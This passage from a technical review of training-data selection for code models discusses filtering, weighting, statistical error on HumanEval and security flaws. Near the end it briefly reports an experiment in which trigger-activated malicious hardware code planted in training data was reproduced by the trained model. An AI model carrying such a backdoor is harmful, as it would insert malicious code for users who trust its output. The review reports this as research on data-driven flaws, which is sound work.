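where zᵢ is how strongly the document points in direction i, sᵢ is the share of the chosen documents' content in that direction, and λ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose there are only two directions, and 90% of the chosen content lies in one of them. A document that points entirely in the common direction scores 1/0.9, or about 1.1, while one that points in the rare direction scores 1/0.1 = 10.

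The researchers trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, using web text alone or a mixture of 70% web text and 30% code. They measured code performance in bits per byte, which is the model's loss on correct solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems, so lower is better. The language score is average accuracy on seven tests of general knowledge and reasoning:

| Web text used | Code, web text only (bits per byte) | Language, web text only (%) | Code, with code data added (bits per byte) | Language, with code data added (%) |
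|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadest 40% | 2.564 | 48.9 | 0.625 | 49.9 |
| Highest-quality 40% | 2.668 | 50.2 | 0.637 | 51.5 |
| Random | 2.732 | 47.7 | 0.645 | 49.3 |

The quality filter gave the best language scores but was worse for code than the broad selection. Ma and colleagues explain that the filter, which was trained to recognize text resembling questions and answers, removed too many pages about programming. Adding code data reduced the gap from 0.103 to 0.012 bits per byte. The filtered text still gave better results on code than random text.

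The choice of code mattered more than the choice of web text. With the quality-filtered web text, replacing a random half of the code files with the broadest half lowered the loss from 0.663 to 0.637 bits per byte. This gain is about twice the gap of 0.012 that remained between the two kinds of web text. A developer can therefore filter web text for quality and recover much of the lost code performance by choosing varied code. But the experiment didn't measure whether the models' programs passed tests, and such a small gap may have little effect on that.

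Reflection AI avoids the problem by sorting web pages by subject before filtering them. Standard filters for web text would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in its collections of pages about code, mathematics and science.

For ordinary language tasks, breadth seems to matter less. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 ways of selecting web text for models of up to 800 million parameters. Training on documents that a language model rated as informative gave better results than training on the full dataset, even when only 10% of the documents were kept. The best methods for broad coverage often only matched the full dataset. These experiments did not test code selection, and the quality filter in the study by Ma and colleagues also did best on language. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how a filter designed for prose affects other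 subjects.

### Smaller and weaker models

A capable model can learn from examples that are too hard for a weaker one. In reinforcement learning, a low pass rate shows that the examples are too hard. This is harder to notice in supervised fine-tuning, because the model can always train on the written solution.

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long worked solutions or solutions from larger teacher models, and often learned more from shorter, simpler ones. Mixing long and short solutions worked better than using either kind alone. The experiments used mathematics problems, so the effect on code may differ.

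The OpenThoughts experiments that favored long teacher answers trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a much smaller model might not gain from selecting the examples with the longest answers. Training on LASER's selected examples, for instance, beat training on the full pool for every model except the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters. However, more capable models don't always need longer solutions, perhaps because they can skip steps that a weaker model needs.

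Research on preference training has produced similarly conflicting results. In this kind of training, each example is a pair of answers to the same request, and the model learns to favor the better one. A pair counts as easy if a reward model, which scores answers, gives the two very different scores. Easy pairs were more useful in some studies, and hard pairs were more useful in others.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a study for the 2026 ICLR conference, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to separate the effect of difficulty from other influences. One likely influence is labeling error, because a reward model can more easily confuse two answers of similar quality, so they assumed access to a perfect reward model. Easier pairs of answers still gave consistently better results, especially for smaller models, and the advantage remained when the researchers added noise to the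 scores. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on all of them.

Labeling errors therefore can't be the whole reason that easy pairs work better. A pair's difficulty here depends on how close the two programs are in quality, not on how hard the task is. Two programs for a very hard contest problem form an easy pair if one works and the other is nonsense, while two good solutions to a simple exercise form a hard pair. So the result doesn't imply that developers should prefer easy programming problems.

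### Sampling by quality tier

Developers can combine filtering with weighting by sorting data into quality tiers and setting the number of passes for each, instead of choosing one cutoff. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) repeated the highest tiers of web text several times and left out the medium tier.

*Olmo 3* (2025) compares graded sampling, which repeats better data more often while retaining a wider range of documents, with simple cutoffs. The cutoffs kept the top 50%, 30%, 10% or 5% of the data and repeated it as needed, up to about 11 times for the smallest set. Graded sampling gave better results than any of the cutoffs.

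The advantage of graded weights also depends on data supply. Fang and colleagues chose 138 billion training tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model. When they chose from 3.8 trillion tokens, the model did best with one copy of each of the best documents, scoring 46.1% on language tasks compared with 44.4% for a random sample. When they had only 280 billion tokens to choose from, it was better to include weaker documents and give the better ones extra copies. Graded weights help when good data is scarce because they avoid both discarding the weaker documents and repeating the best ones too often.

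### Training order

Many developers also change the data weights during training, using broad data early and high-scoring data late. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report from JD.com, describes four pretraining stages: varied text, then a mixture with much more code and mathematics, then a smaller high-quality selection, and finally long documents. JD.com scores code with a small model and treats scores above 6 as high quality and scores between 2.5 and 6 as medium. The code model in *Every Sample Matters* (2025) trained on about 95 billion tokens of its best-rated code in the final stage, when the learning rate falls.

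This order should help because later training is less likely to overwrite what the model learns from the final data, and small steps let the model adapt to the style of that data. Influence rankings also change as a model learns, so the best files early in training may not be the best later. But developers usually change both the amount of good data and when it appears in training. To measure the effect of order alone, they would have to train one model on the staged data and another on the same files in random order.

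Training can start with high-quality data instead of working up to it. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports making four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, then training on a final mixture that was about 21% code. The final stage did more to add reasoning and programming skills than to raise the general quality of the text.

Ordering code examples from easy to hard has weaker support. JD.com mixed all the examples together in supervised fine-tuning instead of ordering them, but did not publish a comparison. In reinforcement learning, the experiment with star-shaped networks showed that some easier problems help a model solve harder ones. But that experiment mixed both sizes from the start, so the developers didn't need to impose an order.

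GRPO partly creates an easy-to-hard order by itself, because harder problems contribute to training only once the model sometimes solves them. Sorting the problems in advance could still save computing time by postponing attempts that would almost certainly fail, but it wouldn't necessarily produce a better model.

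## How far the selection experiments can be trusted

A higher benchmark score after filtering doesn't prove that the filter chose better data. The model trained on filtered data may have trained for longer than the baseline, or scored higher by luck on a benchmark of only 164 problems.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To measure the effect of a dataset, researchers need to keep everything else the same: the starting model, the number of training tokens, settings such as the learning rate, and the rest of the data mixture. Fujii and colleagues did this for SwallowCode by changing only the code in the training mixture. Xing and colleagues trained their model from scratch so that earlier training on other data couldn't affect the results.

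Training two models on the same number of examples doesn't make the comparison fair, because the dataset with longer examples supplies more text. SwallowCode's second rewriting stage lengthened the average file, so matching by files would have given the model trained on its output 52% more text than the model trained on the first stage's output. Fujii and colleagues matched by tokens instead, and the second-stage model scored higher even though it was trained on only about 9.6 million files, compared with 14.6 million for the first-stage model.

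Fixing the number of passes causes a similar problem. Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation*, compared five ways of improving fine-tuning data and allowed ten passes over each dataset. Their selection method kept 20% of the examples, so ten passes took a fifth as many training steps as they would on the full dataset. On MBPP, with 64 examples per step, this was about 12 steps instead of 58.

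The models trained on the selected MBPP tasks scored 2.5 points higher on average. The selected tasks may have been better, or the shorter training may have disturbed the starting models less. The researchers kept the checkpoint from each run that scored best on separate validation problems, which reduces the concern about training length but doesn't remove it. Training on a random 20% of the tasks would have distinguished the two explanations.

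### Sampling error on 164 problems

HumanEval's problems are a small sample of all the similar problems that people could have written. If a model solves a share p of N problems, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

For a score of 30% on 164 problems, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/164) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. Another 164 problems of the same kind could easily have given 27% or 33%.

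If two models have independent errors of this size, the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times as large, or 5.1 points. The gap must therefore reach about 10 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A one-point gain on a single run amounts to fewer than two problems and is very weak evidence of improvement. SwallowCode's 17-point lead over Stack-Edu is more than three standard errors and is very unlikely to be due to the choice of problems.

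Testing both models on the same problems narrows the error, because an easy problem tends to raise both scores and a hard one tends to lower both. With one attempt per problem, only the problems that exactly one model solves affect the gap. If b is the number that only the first model solves and c the number that only the second solves, then

SE of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Suppose one model solves 49 problems and the other solves 61, a gap of 7.3 points. Treating the scores as independent gives the gap a standard error of 5.2 points. But if 43 of the problems are solved by both models, the first model alone solves 6 (b) and the second alone solves 18 (c), and the standard error falls to 2.9 points.

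Some of the remaining error comes from the models themselves, which can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation from the error due to the choice of problems. Averaging many attempts reduces only the variation between attempts, but for most pairs of models that is the larger part. Wang estimates how large a gap on HumanEval must be to meet the 5% standard when models score about 50%:

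| Method of comparison | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|
| Scores treated as independent, one attempt per problem | 11 |
| Scores treated as independent, many attempts averaged | 8 |
| Problem-by-problem comparison, one attempt each | 8 |
| Problem-by-problem comparison, many attempts averaged | 2 to 4 |

Many differences between selection methods are too small to meet this standard. For example, Lv and colleagues' combination of clustering and difficulty beat random selection by 6 points on HumanEval with one attempt per problem.

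*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the score differences between models, with the standard errors of those differences, alongside the scores. It also gives a formula for calculating standard errors when questions are related. This matters for MultiPL-E because translating one problem into 18 languages doesn't produce 18 independent tests.

Trying many filters and reporting the best also inflates the result. If ten equally good datasets have independent errors of 2 points each, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Testing the winner again on new problems would correct for this.

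### What repeated training runs add

Two training runs on the same data produce different models because the initial parameters and the order of the examples vary. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model three times on each of 25 text datasets. On most question-answering tasks, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 points for some datasets. At that level, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Averaging three runs per dataset reduces it to 1.6 points.

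Most experiments on selecting code use only one run per dataset, but a model's scores at successive checkpoints give some idea of how stable a result is. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models and found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between runs also varied more over the last checkpoints of a single run. However, checkpoints can only partly replace repeated runs, because checkpoints from the same run share most of their training.

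The checkpoints published by Fujii and colleagues show the difference between a small gain and a large one. The table gives the gain from removing files with syntax errors and SwallowCode's lead over Stack-Edu, in percentage points:

| Training tokens (billions) | Syntax filter, HumanEval | Syntax filter, HumanEval+ | SwallowCode, HumanEval | SwallowCode, HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.4 | +0.4 | +11.0 | +13.9 |
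| 20 | +1.6 | +0.8 | +18.5 | +16.7 |
| 30 | +3.0 | +1.7 | +15.4 | +18.3 |
| 40 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +15.3 | +15.4 |
| 50 | +1.0 | −0.3 | +17.0 | +16.1 |

The syntax filter's gain is small and disappears on HumanEval+, so this experiment doesn't establish that the filter helps. SwallowCode leads by at least 11 points throughout. More training runs would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't reduce the error from testing on the same 164 problems.

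### Benchmark problems in the training data

Leaked benchmark problems may have little effect on the gap between two models if both training sets contain the same ones, but a filter can concentrate them. A filter for algorithmic code that discarded seven-eighths of the tokens but kept every copy of a benchmark problem would give those copies about eight times as much weight in a training run of the same length. The reliability of the comparison therefore depends on how well the developers removed such copies beforehand.

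A common check is exact n-gram matching. The software cuts each benchmark problem into overlapping runs of n words or tokens and removes any training file that contains one. A small n flags harmless files that share common phrases, while a large n misses copies with minor edits. With n = 10, changing every tenth word of a 50-word description avoids a match, even though 45 of the words are the same.

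Matching also misses paraphrases and most translations into another language. A teacher model trained on the benchmark can generate new exercises with the same solutions but different wording.

He et al. describe mixed evidence on how much leakage matters. GPT-4's developers found possible overlap with 25% of HumanEval but estimated that this affected the score only slightly. In a controlled experiment with leaked problems, accuracy stayed high, but the share of answers that followed an instruction to add comments fell from 47% to 2.4%. A model can therefore score well by repeating memorized answers instead of following the request.

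New problems are a better safeguard, provided they appeared after the data for the starting model, the training set and any teacher model was collected. He et al. cite lower scores on contest problems from 2024 than on older ones. The new problems may be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that models had memorized the old ones. Any difference in difficulty matters less when comparing two datasets, because the models trained on them are tested on the same new problems.

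### Do small-model rankings hold for larger models?

Developers usually compare datasets by training small models on them, then train a large model on the best dataset. Magnusson and colleagues tested this practice with 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each pair of their 25 datasets, they checked whether the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model.

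Comparing the average scores of 150-million-parameter models on ten question-answering benchmarks gave the correct choice for about 80% of pairs. That is about 60 wrong choices across the 300 possible pairs, compared with 150 for random guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same amount of computing.

On HumanEval and MBPP, the small models' accuracy barely predicted the ranking of the datasets, because the problems were too hard for them. Comparing the probability that each model gave to the correct solutions instead raised the share of right choices to about 80%, but this didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. This measure may also favor datasets written in the same style as the benchmark's solutions, which is a form of the problem of training data resembling the test.

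Heineman and colleagues looked for a way to tell which benchmarks make small experiments reliable. They divided the spread of scores across datasets by the variation over a model's final checkpoints:

signal-to-noise ratio = [(highest score − lowest score) / average score] / [standard deviation over final checkpoints / average score]

A benchmark's signal is the range of scores across models trained with similar amounts of computing, divided by their average. Its noise is the standard deviation of checkpoint scores, divided by their average. Suppose model scores range from 20% to 30% with an average of 25%, and checkpoint scores also average 25% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal is then 0.4, the noise is 0.02 and the ratio between them is 20. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often experiments on small models identified the right dataset, while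 neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well. Averaging scores over several checkpoints also made the choice of dataset more reliable.

These results cover models of up to 1 billion parameters and mainly web text, so they don't show how often a ranking of code filters would stay the same at 30 billion. The 80% figure also includes pairs of very different datasets, and two versions of one filter would probably be harder to rank. Some rankings reverse for systematic reasons, as in Mohri and colleagues' experiments, where filtering helped the smallest model but eventually limited the performance of larger ones. Small experiments are therefore a particularly weak guide to how strict a filter should be.

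### Five techniques and two kinds of quality

Kuang and colleagues measured the quality of the generated code as well as its correctness. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder series and two from Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.2 series, on data from APPS, CodeContests and MBPP. They tested five techniques:

- Augmentation adds variants of a program that behave the same way.
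- Cleaning removes programs with errors or severe warnings.
- Selection keeps the 20% of examples with the most consistent style.
- Synthesis has Gemini 2.0 Flash write new solutions and keeps those that pass the tests.
- Refactoring runs automatic tools that tidy the formatting and remove unused code.

They also tried all ten pairs of techniques. The table averages the results over the four models, and averages the two quality measures over the three benchmarks as well:

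| Training data | APPS pass@1 (%) | CodeContests pass@1 (%) | MBPP pass@1 (%) | Code-smell score (0–10) | Maintainability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.8 | 6.4 | 39.0 | 4.5 | 64.9 |
| Augmentation | 9.2 | 7.0 | 39.1 | 5.1 | 62.1 |
| Cleaning | 9.7 | 7.0 | 41.1 | 5.0 | 66.6 |
| Selection | 9.5 | 9.0 | 41.5 | 5.1 | 70.6 |
| Synthesis | 14.2 | 11.1 | 43.7 | 5.2 | 61.8 |
| Refactoring | 10.0 | 7.0 | 42.0 | 4.9 | 68.0 |
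| Synthesis and refactoring | 14.3 | 8.6 | 43.9 | 6.1 | 62.0 |

Synthesis helped correctness most, improving pass@1 for every model on every benchmark. Such consistent gains are unlikely to be due to chance, although the researchers ran each experiment only once. The new solutions came from a much stronger model, so the gains may reflect that model's knowledge as well as cleaner data.

The paper mostly reports relative gains, which can make small differences look large. On CodeContests, synthesis improved pass@1 by 74%, but the test has only 122 problems. Out of 488 attempts, the four models together produced 54 correct solutions instead of 31. Cleaning's relative gain of almost 10% is three more correct solutions.

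Most combinations improved correctness no more than the better of the two techniques did alone. Synthesis with refactoring beat synthesis alone by only 0.15 points on APPS and MBPP, and did 2.5 points worse on CodeContests. Combinations did improve the code's style, raising the average code-smell score in 28 of 30 cases compared with the original data. Synthesis with refactoring had the highest score on all three benchmarks.

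The code-smell score starts at 10 and subtracts points for problems found by the linter pylint, so higher is better. The maintainability index depends heavily on length:

MI = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23C − 16.2 ln L) / 171

V measures the program's size and vocabulary, C counts its independent paths and L is its number of lines. Doubling the number of lines lowers the index by 6.6 points if nothing else changes. Models trained on synthetic solutions wrote 24 lines on average, compared with 19 for those trained on cleaned, selected or refactored data. The extra lines account for roughly a third of the difference in the index.

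Both measures also include programs that don't work. On every benchmark, an average of more than half of the programs failed their tests, and a short program that omits half of the task can get an excellent maintainability score. Comparing only correct solutions to the same problems would show more clearly whether training on a dataset leads models to write maintainable code.

### Security flaws and other faults that tests miss

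A filter that keeps only solutions that pass their tests can still keep unsafe code. For example, a function might look up a user by inserting the name directly into a database query. It would pass tests that use ordinary names, but an attacker could enter a name containing database commands and read other people's records.

In their 2026 review, He and colleagues found ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure generated code. One audit of a training corpus found 19,944 files whose newer versions fix known vulnerabilities. In another study, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot reproduced vulnerable patterns more often than the corrected ones. These studies show that flaws occur in both training data and generated code, but they don't prove that the flaws in the data caused those in the generated code.

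Experiments that change the training data give stronger evidence. In one, researchers planted malicious hardware-design code that contained a trigger, and the trained model reproduced the malicious code when the trigger appeared. This shows that models can learn a flaw from their data, but not how often this happens with ordinary GitHub code. In another experiment, a manually checked set of security fixes gave better results for both security and correctness than an unchecked set about 19 times as large.

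Models can also reproduce outdated and faulty code from their training data. Several papers link outdated library calls in that data to the same calls in generated code. But removing faulty code can have little effect. In one comparison, removing syntax errors from the training data reduced the share of invalid generated programs only from 7.13% to 6.68%.

There is much less evidence on maintainability. The review identified 101 links between a flaw in training data and a flaw in generated code, 61 of which concerned correctness. Only one paper linked poorly structured training code to poorly structured output. It measured problems in the output and suggested unfiltered public code as the cause, but did not test that explanation.

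Researchers could compare datasets on security by scanning the generated code, but scanners miss some flaws. He et al. describe a scanner with 189 rules that detected 79% of the insecure patterns it was designed to find. A dataset could therefore appear safer only because models trained on it make mistakes that the scanner doesn't recognize.
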